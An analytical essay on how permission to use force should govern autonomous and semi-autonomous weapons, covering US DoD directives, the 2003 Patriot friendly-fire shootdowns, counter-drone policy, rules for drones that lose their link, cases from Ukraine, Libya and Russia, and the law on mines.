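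The objection is much weaker when the attacker is a missile or a drone, since stopping it kills nobody unless the system has misidentified it. It also matters less in an armed conflict, where forces may attack enemy combatants without waiting for a threat. A sensible peacetime rule might let a vehicle with nobody aboard shoot at uncrewed threats to itself, but have an operator decide whether to fire on any contact that could have people aboard.

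### Why permission comes before the attack

A missile that a radar detects at 30 km arrives in 100 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in about 43 seconds at 700. The defenders have less time than that to decide, because their interceptor has to hit the missile at a safe distance. If they want to hit it 10 km away, an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second needs 10 seconds to get there. They must therefore launch within about 57 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or about 19 seconds of detecting the faster one.

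In that time the crew has to get a steady track, classify it, check that it is not a friendly aircraft and fire. If a headquarters takes 30 seconds to approve a shot, the crew has time to ask about the slower missile but not the faster one. Four of the faster missiles arriving together would leave the crew less than five seconds for each. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand which tracks the unit may engage, and for the heaviest raids may have to let the system engage them without separate approval.

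### The US exception for local defence

The US Department of Defense directive of 2012 required a senior review of autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempted certain supervised autonomous weapons used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The 2023 directive widened this exemption.

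| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Permitted targets | Any, except humans selected as targets | "Materiel targets" |
| Installations with people | Static defence | Static defence, including by a networked weapon somewhere else |
| Vehicles and vessels with people aboard | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt when they are deployed on operations |
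| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for places and platforms with people, but no such condition for uncrewed ones |

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that it required the weapon to be in the same place as people who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops this requirement, so the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

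Scharre also points out that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles lacks the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. As worded, the exemption is therefore broader for a weapon that protects an empty boat than for one that protects a destroyer's crew, although firing quickly matters less when no one is aboard. The drafters may not have noticed this difference.

Scharre considers the substance of the exemption unchanged by the move from "selecting humans as targets" to "materiel targets". Materiel is the US military's term for equipment. Both versions exclude a weapon that picks out people, such as soldiers on foot. But he counts aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets, and an aircraft is materiel even with people aboard.

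### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its missiles nevertheless destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

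The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in a Patriot battery's computer, and the symbol on the battery crew's radar screen indicated that one was coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They interrogated the track electronically, received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

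The crew had followed its rules of engagement for self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation reached the same conclusion. The British board also blamed the rules, which it judged too weak to prevent a battery from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and engaging it in self-defence. As with the speedboat in the harbour, the crew correctly applied its permission to use force, but to a target that the machine had misidentified.

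The board traced the misidentification to the computer's criteria. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them very broad. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew had few ways to discover the mistake. The main one was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft replies automatically to a coded signal. IFF had an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and an encrypted code, Mode 4. The battery could send the Mode 4 signal, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know they needed to follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF. A missing reply could therefore mean either an enemy missile or a friendly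 aircraft with broken equipment.

A fuller picture of the airspace might have helped the crew identify the Tornado, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its only contact with battalion headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board also found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they were unlikely to wait.

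The second shootdown came on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the Patriot system classified his jet as a ballistic missile. Shooting down ballistic missiles was the batteries' main task, so self-defence was not needed to justify the shot.

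Less is publicly known about this case. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported from Central Command's summary that two Patriot batteries misidentified the jet and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not explain why the batteries made the error or which procedures the soldiers violated. A *Washington Post* report of December 2004, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, also attributes the shootdown to operators at two batteries. If both batteries relied on the same kind of software and training, their agreement was weak confirmation of the jet's identity.

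Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But Hawley notes that US batteries made only 11 engagements in all, so the two against friendly aircraft were 18% of the total.

That proportion is largely due to the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, it would make two such mistakes on average. Even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous when almost everything it observes is friendly.

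Patriot crews could veto a shot, but they were poorly prepared to catch such errors. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Hawley found that operational tests had already revealed problems with how the system classified tracks, but developers had not fully fixed them and crew training had not covered them. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to follow everything in the air. Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry as calling Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

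Pilots can make the same mistake without an automatic classifier. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that satellite radios improved the link between a battalion and the higher headquarters that holds identification and engagement authority. It also reports that new software classified airborne objects better and that the Army revised its tactics and procedures. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning whenever the Tornado's IFF fails.

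These measures improve the information on which a crew or a computer acts. The Defense Science Board went further and asked for more operator control over a battery, with new software, displays and training. More control takes more time, which a crew facing a large raid may not have. In Iraq, however, there were nine missile engagements in 30 days, so a slower setting could have been used most of the time. The argument for automatic fire depends on the attack a unit is facing, so a commander should be able to change the setting as the threat changes.

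### Drones over military bases

A small drone that appears 2 km away and flies at 20 metres per second takes 100 seconds to arrive, the same time the slower missile takes from 30 km. The drone may carry explosives, but it may also be filming the base or belong to a lost hobbyist.

Machines already help stop such drones. *US base commanders to have more say in defeating drone intrusions* (Fletcher, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had awarded a contract for two DroneHunter 4700 systems, which use artificial intelligence and nets to pursue and capture other drones in the air.

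An interceptor can automate the chase without choosing its own target. If an operator has to select the intruder, the interceptor is semi-autonomous under the 2023 directive and needs no senior review. If the system selects the intruder itself, it can use the local-defence exemption only against time-critical or saturation attacks. A swarm heading for the barracks fits that description, but a single drone with a camera does not obviously fit, so an autonomous gun meant to shoot it down would seem to need the full review. Jammers face fewer restrictions because the directive also exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, and this exemption does not require an operator to supervise them.

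In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on when bases in the United States may act against drones. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a Pentagon fact sheet, explains that commanders may now act beyond their base's fence line and that unauthorised surveillance can count as a threat. Treating surveillance as a threat goes beyond self-defence under the standing rules, because a drone that is only filming poses no imminent threat of force.

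The department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and had commanders weigh the "totality of circumstances". This standard gives an experienced officer useful freedom, but an engineer cannot program it directly. Each base that wanted automatic engagement would have to turn the guidance into its own list of speeds, distances and flight paths, so two bases could easily treat the same drone differently.

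Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 targets delays in radio-frequency approval, safety reviews and permission to connect equipment to military networks, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The department's press release, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, states that the memorandum does not change existing policies or procedures for the operational use of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports the same.

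The memorandum gives a base commander no more permission to shoot than before, but the commander may get counter-drone equipment sooner. Its wording could mislead a reader on this point, because it refers throughout to the "employment" of counter-drone systems. Officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for refusing a request. If an approval authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. A corrected copy followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrections concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

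Faster approval can still affect what a machine shoots at. Under the memorandum, a service that has reviewed a weapon's safety must not repeat the review for an identical set-up and use case, unless a significant change has brought a new risk. This avoids repeat work when two similar bases buy the same jammer. But the Patriot battery in Kuwait also had an established system, and its criteria, which covered missiles from anywhere in the world, were too broad for an airspace full of friendly aircraft. Whoever decides whether a second base counts as the same use case should compare the civilian and friendly traffic around the two bases, as well as their equipment.

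## What happens to the permission when the operator's link is lost?

An operator can veto a machine's shot only while a radio link carries the machine's images to the operator and the operator's orders back. The link can be lost because an enemy jams it, a hill blocks it, the machine flies out of range, or a part fails. In each case the machine detects only that messages have stopped arriving. It still has the permission it started with, but nobody can tell it that a target has turned out to be a friend.

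Soldiers who lose radio contact usually carry on under their last orders, and they can notice when those orders no longer make sense. For a machine, someone has to write instructions before launch that specify what it should do if it loses its link to the operator.

### Four rules for a lost link

Suppose a commander sends out a drone with three small missiles to hunt mobile rocket launchers. At minute 0 she gives it standing permission to attack any launcher in a 5 km by 5 km square until minute 30. An operator watches its video, can select a target for it and can veto any attack. At minute 8 the operator selects launcher A. At minute 10, before the drone is close enough to fire, an enemy jams the link. At minute 12 launcher B drives out of a wood inside the square. The drone's camera also picks up the lorry carrying the jammer, but the lorry does not match the target profile.

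The drone's behaviour depends on which of four rules its designers have installed.

| Rule when the link is lost | Launcher A, selected at minute 8 | Launcher B, first seen at minute 12 | Jammer lorry, outside the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission ends | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Permission continues for selected targets | Fires | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Permission continues for anything that fits the profile | Fires | Fires | Holds fire |
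| Permission widens | Fires | Fires | Fires |

Ending the permission is the most cautious rule, but designers must still decide whether the drone then flies home, circles until the link returns or crashes on empty ground. They must also decide how long the link must be down before the permission ends. A limit of one second would disarm the drone whenever a turn blocked its antenna, while a limit of five minutes would let it attack launcher B. If the jamming stops at minute 14, the old permission could resume automatically, or the operator could have to give it again. Asking again seems better, since the operator can be reached again and may have learned something in the meantime.

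If the permission continues only for targets already selected, the drone carries out a decision that a person made while looking at launcher A. It can be hard to confirm that the vehicle in the camera is still launcher A. If both launchers drive into a wood and one comes out, the drone may have only an even chance of identifying it correctly. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. Letting the drones search the area for individual tanks would arguably disconnect the attack from the human judgement. An operator still in contact could select targets again. If the link is lost, a strict version of the rule would have the drones hold fire on any tank they had not tracked continuously since it was selected.

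Under the profile rule, the drone fires at launcher B, which nobody has looked at. Suppose friendly troops captured it an hour ago and the operator knows. With a working link, the operator would veto the shot. The jamming leaves the written permission unchanged but removes the operator's supervision. If the original permission had covered only targets that the operator selected, the profile rule would also let the drone select targets itself, which it was not allowed to do while the link worked.

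Widening the drone's permission when the link is lost has some logic, since destroying the jammer would restore the link. The commander could have written in advance that the drone may attack a jammer if it loses contact. The decision to attack would then be hers, with the lost link as one of its conditions. If she did not write this, no human has approved an attack on the lorry.

### Jamming and recall

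If a drone's permission to attack ends when its link is lost, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link, but if permission continues, the operator can't call the attack off. Suppose, hypothetically, that an enemy jams 60 of an army's drones, and that operators with a working link call off one attack in 20 because they notice something wrong. If permission ends, the army loses 57 attacks it wanted and avoids three that operators would have called off. If permission continues, all 60 attacks go ahead, including those three.

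Whether the 57 are worth the three depends mostly on what is near the targets. A commander might accept the trade-off over open sea or an empty trench line but refuse it over a town. The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that the drone finds its targets as reliably alone as with help.

Ending the permission when the link is lost encourages the enemy to jam the link. Continuing the permission removes much of that incentive, but if the enemy jams the link anyway, the operator can no longer veto an attack to protect people near the target, who may be the enemy's own civilians.

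A time limit can serve as a compromise between ending the permission as soon as the link is lost and letting it continue. Each message from the operator might renew the permission for three minutes. The drone that loses contact at minute 10 could then fire at launcher B at minute 12, but not at a launcher that appears at minute 14. The commander accepts that the drone can't be recalled during those three minutes, and the enemy has to jam the link for longer than that to stop it from firing. Designers could also narrow the permission during those minutes, for example by forbidding attacks on any target that has another vehicle within 200 metres of it.

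Better communications also help, and both sides in Ukraine fly some drones on fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but limits their range and can break. Any recall signal also needs protection against forgery, because an enemy who can fake one could call off an attack without jamming the link.

### What the US directives require

The first US directive on autonomous weapons, issued by the Department of Defense in November 2012, set a lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed platforms or integrated with them. Engineers had to design such a weapon so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", it "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" other than those "previously selected by an authorized human operator". Under this selected-target rule, the drone could finish its attack on launcher A but not begin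 one on launcher B.

The 2012 rule only set a condition for ordinary approval. A weapon that did not meet it could still go ahead after senior review, and in cases of urgent military need the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive all of that review except the legal part.

The Department of Defense's January 2023 directive omits the sentence and has no separate rule for what a semi-autonomous weapon must do when communications fail. It does strengthen another clause, which limits engagements whether or not the link is working.

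In 2012 this clause covered only time. A weapon that could not complete an engagement in the time its commander and operator intended had to terminate it or "seek additional human operator input before continuing". The 2023 text requires weapons to "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Human Rights Watch welcomes the added limits, though it considers the directive inadequate overall.

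The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters for a jammed drone, which can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives but cannot obtain an answer. Under the 2023 wording, its only option is therefore to stop if it reaches a limit before finishing. The drafters may not have had jamming in mind when they changed the verb.

However, the clause takes effect at the limit, not when the link fails. In the invented case, the drone loses contact at minute 10 and its permission runs to minute 30, so the clause by itself would allow 20 more minutes of attacks inside the square. Scharre and Human Rights Watch both note that the testing standard is also softer. In 2012 testing had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, and now it has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

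Neither of them discusses the missing sentence on lost communications, so the reason for its removal has to be inferred from the text. The sentence may have been redundant, because a weapon built to choose new targets after losing its link is by definition not semi-autonomous, and the 2023 directive handles it through classification. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone programmed to attack launcher B under jamming has such a mode and would need the review, unless another exemption applied.

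The 2012 rule specified what the weapon must not do, and testers could check compliance by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacked something new. The new test depends on the weapon's intended use, even when the software could pick targets by itself. The directive does list jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but that requirement is harder to check than the 2012 rule.

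The 2023 exemptions for defensive weapons allow the human supervisor to be somewhere else. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) points out that the weapon may therefore still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. That could save lives when an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also lead to deaths when the system makes an error like those of the Patriot batteries in 2003.

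The directive's definitions suggest a stricter reading. The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, which operators must be able to stop, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Since communications loss can cause a failure, a weapon that nobody can stop when the network is down is arguably not operator-supervised. It could still qualify if it held fire automatically, or if a person stood close enough to switch it off. The exemption paragraph does not mention that operators must be able to stop the weapon, so an official reading quickly could miss this requirement.

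Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University raised a related concern with Breaking Defense about the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. He argued that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. That reading would be most tempting when a drone is jammed and surrounded by enemy forces.

A revision could settle these points. A presidential memorandum dated 5 June 2026 ordered one within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September. The memorandum also requires annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be a simple first step.

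### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Losing the link ends the attack for most drones in Ukraine, regardless of the rules of engagement. CSIS reports that most uncrewed systems need a continuous connection to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. When jamming, terrain or distance breaks that connection, they fall or drift off course. A strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using its camera feed, typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

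Terminal guidance lets the drone carry out that decision after the link is lost. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the last part of the flight. This helps against jammers near the target, and against hills that block the signal as the drone descends. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could similarly pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, although operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only in the final dive.

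This is the selected-target rule in practice, and it suits a short final approach. If the pilot marks a vehicle ten seconds before impact, little can change before the drone arrives. Over two minutes, the vehicle may pass behind a building and the tracker may fix on a different vehicle. The longer the software has to track the target without the pilot, the more the attack relies on the software recognising that target again.

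CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. Neither function by itself means that a drone chooses what to attack. Recognition software, for example, may only draw a box around a tank for the pilot to accept or ignore. CSIS gives no figures on how often terminal guidance hits the object the pilot marked.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU or SSU) attacked air bases deep inside Russia. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, reports that the operation used 117 first-person-view drones. Russian lorry drivers who did not know what they were carrying brought the drones to within 5 to 10 km of the bases. The container roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

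People chose the targets beforehand. Interfax-Ukraine, a news agency, quotes Vasyl Malyuk, then head of the SBU, as saying that each operator was assigned a specific aircraft and had a model of the terrain to study. The SBU's *June 1, 2025* states that President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the operation and Malyuk led it.

The SBU also claims that some drones completed their attacks without their pilots. According to its statement, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, drones that lost their signal switched to "artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and the warhead went off automatically when a drone reached a "specifically designated target". In Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, the SBU describes the control method as a combination of autonomous algorithms and manual intervention.

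Outside accounts differ on how much the software did. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the autopilot as ArduPilot, an old open-source program popular with hobbyists, which kept the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. It also cites reports that the planners used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data so that the drones could aim at weak points. Just Security describes onboard computer vision that identified and prioritised targets, though operators still selected the final target groups on their screens.

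Following a stored route without a signal is navigation and requires no decision about whom to attack. If a drone then struck the aircraft its operator had been given as a target, it followed the selected-target rule. Whether it followed the rule would be less clear if that aircraft had moved and the software chose the bomber next to it. Under the US definitions, the bombers parked on one airfield that morning might count as a specific target group, in which case the drone would still be semi-autonomous. None of these accounts gives the number of drones that lost contact or shows that any drone picked a substitute target.

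### The V2U and the Kargu-2

Russia's V2U is a stronger candidate for the profile rule. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, losing the link changes little, because the weapon's permission to attack never depended on it.

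CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's V2U drone is. It states that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements might be consistent if CSIS means different things by autonomy, but it does not explain the difference.

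Russia's use of the V2U seems well supported, but the claim that the weapon can select targets by itself rests largely on Ukrainian accounts. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but it also has the best opportunity to examine wreckage. Recovering a computer that could choose targets would not prove that it chose the target in a particular attack. Before launch, the crew might have loaded a picture of one building or a library of vehicles, which would be very different permissions.

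There is a similar gap in the evidence in the dispute over the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The drone appeared in a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the civil war in Libya. According to Just Security's summary of the case, the Libyan government's side used it to identify and engage supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. STM disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full.

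A drone needs no data connection to continue towards a convoy its operator has selected or to search for a convoy itself, so the lack of a connection does not show which happened. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know when the operator last saw the target, what the software was set to attack, and whether the drone changed targets after losing contact. They cannot learn this from STM's description of how operators should use the weapon, because a user in Libya could have ignored it. Such a weapon may have attacked people on its own, but the case is weak evidence that one did.

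### When silence widens authority

Nuclear planners have faced the same trade-off between jamming and recall, but with human commanders instead of machines. If only a head of government can order a nuclear strike, an enemy may be able to prevent any reply by killing that person or cutting communications. Declassified records show that in the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior US commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was no time or means to get a decision from him. His two successors kept versions of the arrangement.

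Britain's letters of last resort serve a similar purpose. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters stay locked on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to published accounts, the likely instructions are to retaliate, hold back, use the commander's own judgement, or join an allied navy. The letter might therefore give a commander authority to fire that he or she lacked the day before. It could also forbid firing, so losing contact with the government widens a commander's authority only if the prime minister has decided that it should.

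Both arrangements deny an enemy the benefit of cutting the link, which is also the best argument for letting a jammed drone continue. But a mistaken belief that the government is gone could start a nuclear war, so silence alone is not meant to be enough. The American commanders could act only if there had been an attack and they could not reach the president. A British submarine commander has to establish that the state has been destroyed and that its radios are not just out of order. The commander can listen for other stations and consult the crew.

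A jammed drone has far less information to act on. Something as ordinary as a hill may break its link several times in one flight, and an enemy can break it on purpose. If losing the link widened the drone's permission, the enemy could partly control what it was allowed to attack, and might choose to jam it over a crowded road. A commander who wants jammers destroyed can get most of the benefit of such a rule by adding them to the target profile before launch, with the same square and deadline as the launchers. The drone could then attack the lorry at minute 12 without a rule that grants it new authority when the link is lost.

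## Does the permission survive the loss of the platform or a change of circumstances?

A jammed drone is still the machine its commander sent, in the place she sent it to. But a mine can drift out of its minefield, a drone can take over the task of one the enemy has destroyed, and a war can stop while weapons are still armed. States wrote rules for drifting mines, the oldest of these cases, more than a century ago.

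### Mines and torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored naval contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

Permission for a drifting mine therefore lasts until an hour after anyone last controlled it. Permission for an anchored mine covers one place, so it ends when the cable snaps and the mine drifts away. Permission for a torpedo covers a single attack, but a modern homing torpedo can turn round and search again, and the 1907 wording does not settle how many passes it may make before it counts as having missed.

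The Convention is weaker on anchored mines that stay where they are. The warring states promise only to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", which the text does not specify. If the states stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. At the end of the war, each state must do its utmost to remove its own mines.

These rules apply only if every state fighting the war has joined the Convention. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that this has not happened in any war since 1907. It adds that the Convention's text effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise without contact. The Convention has still shaped customary law on sea mines, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

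On land, the *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets actual numbers. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, a page on the treaty's status, lists 106 parties and gives 3 December 1998 as the date it took effect. (Most states have also joined a separate treaty of 1997 that bans anti-personnel mines outright.)

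The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. Manufacturers must design them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it permanently, for example when its battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

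Suppose a rocket battery scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them activate. The Protocol allows all 1,000 to stay live until day 30, by which time at least 900 should have destroyed themselves. By day 120 at most one should still work, so if 100 mines failed to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99 of them. The Protocol gives no figure for the 90 days in between. A mine with a dead battery still contains its explosive, and someone has to clear it.

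These are design standards, so a real minefield can do somewhat worse by chance. If each mine has exactly a 10% chance of failing to self-destruct, nearly half of such minefields will have more than 100 mines left on day 30.

The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines sets no numerical limits. Where feasible, such a mine must stop working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which forces placed it. That is arguably the right condition for any permission to use force, but no fuse can detect when it is met, so designers need a substitute such as a timer.

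Under the Protocol, anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand need no self-destruct mechanism if troops fence, mark and monitor the area and clear the mines before they leave. Continued human supervision can therefore replace a built-in time limit.

### What does a permission attach to?

The law on mines can tie permission to a place and a period because most mines stay where they are laid. Drones move, and engineers can copy or replace the software that recognises their targets.

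The commander gave a drone permission to attack rocket launchers in a 5 km by 5 km square until minute 30. Suppose she now sends four such drones under a single order that allows eight attacks in all. Her permission could attach to each drone, to the recognition software, to the mission, or to her as the responsible commander.

| Event | Attached to the vehicle | Attached to the software | Attached to the mission | Attached to the commander |
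|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy destroys drone 1 and drone 2 takes over its task | Ends with drone 1 | Continues | Continues | Continues if her order covers the handover |
| Engineers move the software to a ground vehicle | Ends | Continues | Continues if the task is the same | Stops until she approves the vehicle |
| New recognition software arrives at minute 15 | Continues | Ends | Continues | Stops until she approves the update |
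| The enemy captures drone 3 | Continues | Continues | Ends | Ends |

Attaching permission to the individual drone would defeat much of the purpose of a swarm, in which one drone can finish another's work. But handing permission over can also let the swarm make more attacks than the commander allowed. Suppose the limit is eight, and drone 1 attacks twice but the enemy destroys it before it can report the second attack. The other drones would count one attack used and seven left, so the swarm could make nine in total. The commander could avoid this by giving each drone two attacks and not letting the others use a lost drone's share.

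Drone 1 may also be intact but out of contact, in which case both drones would act on one permission. If messages from the operator renew each drone's permission for three minutes, drone 2 can wait until three minutes after drone 1's last renewal, when drone 1 has to hold fire even if it is still flying. Drone 2 should also carry the same weapon as drone 1, because a larger warhead would invalidate the estimate of civilian harm behind the order.

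Permission attached to software fails when the software moves to different hardware. The harbour system treated a boat as uncrewed if its thermal camera found no person-sized source of heat. The same program on a patrol boat with a cheaper camera would miss more people, so it would fire on more crewed boats even though its code was unchanged.

In the late 2010s Alexander Kott and colleagues designed autonomous software agents for a NATO research group that could move between computers on military networks to hunt for enemy malware. In their design an agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and rules of engagement govern when it may do so. But an agent that moves can act on one computer after another, so the limit depends on which computers it may enter. The consequences of an action can also change when the agent moves, since deleting a suspect file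 might interrupt an office's email for an hour but disable the brakes on a vehicle.

A software update during a mission is harder to notice, because the vehicle, the order and the commander all stay the same. Her order still covers "rocket launchers", but the new software may classify different objects as launchers. The safest course is to install updates before launch. If an update can't wait, the drone could hold fire after installing it until the commander renews the permission.

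The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires further testing when a weapon is changed after its first operational tests. Testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new "operating states". For the drone, these states might be searching, tracking, attacking and holding fire. A "state transition matrix" describes which state can follow which, and a change to it may require new operational tests of the whole system. An update that let the drone start searching for new targets as soon as it lost its link would change the matrix, even if its target profile stayed the same.

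AI tools now write some of this software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and versions they used. That record would help an investigator, but the commander would still need to learn about the update before the drone's next attack.

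If the enemy captures drone 3, the captors need authority from their own commanders to use it. The directive requires protection against tampering by outsiders, in proportion to the harm the tampering could cause. Requiring frequent renewal of the drone's permission gives some protection, provided the captors can't forge the renewal message.

A mine keeps working after control of the ground changes. Under Amended Protocol II, a force that takes over an area with hand-laid anti-personnel mines must fence and guard it as far as feasible until the mines are cleared. The army that lost the area need not maintain those protections unless it regains control. An army that leaves by choice must first clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for the protections and the clearance. Allies that share a swarm could use the same rule, so that control of a drone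 passes only when the receiving commander accepts it.

The commander is the best of the four answers, provided her order makes the permission conditional on the mission, the vehicles and the software version. If one of these changes, the permission lapses unless the order provides for the change. Her death or replacement need not end the permission, since command passes to a successor, but the successor has to know which permissions are still in force.

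### When the situation changes

The law of armed conflict requires people to stop some attacks that they have already begun. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or if the expected civilian harm would be excessive (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*).

The word "apparent" causes difficulty because, if the operator has no link and the drone has no sensor that can detect the change, the change isn't apparent to anyone. The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants must fulfil these duties, and notes that operators of existing defensive systems can cancel or suspend an attack. Bruun and colleagues report that states disagree about how far in advance a user can meet such duties. A commander who expects the situation to change, and knows she won't be able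 to step in, should give permission for a shorter period or not at all.

The arrival of civilians can make an attack unlawful even if the target has not changed. Suppose refugees enter the square at minute 20 and stop beside a launcher. The launcher still fits the profile and is still a military objective, but an operator who sees the refugees may have to suspend the attack until they have moved on. A designer could make the drone hold fire whenever its camera shows people nearby, but a canopy or a lorry's roof would hide them. Under Amended Protocol II, anyone who lays mines must weigh their effects on local civilians for as long as the minefield lasts. The commander could similarly weigh the drone's effects on civilians over all 30 minutes of her permission.

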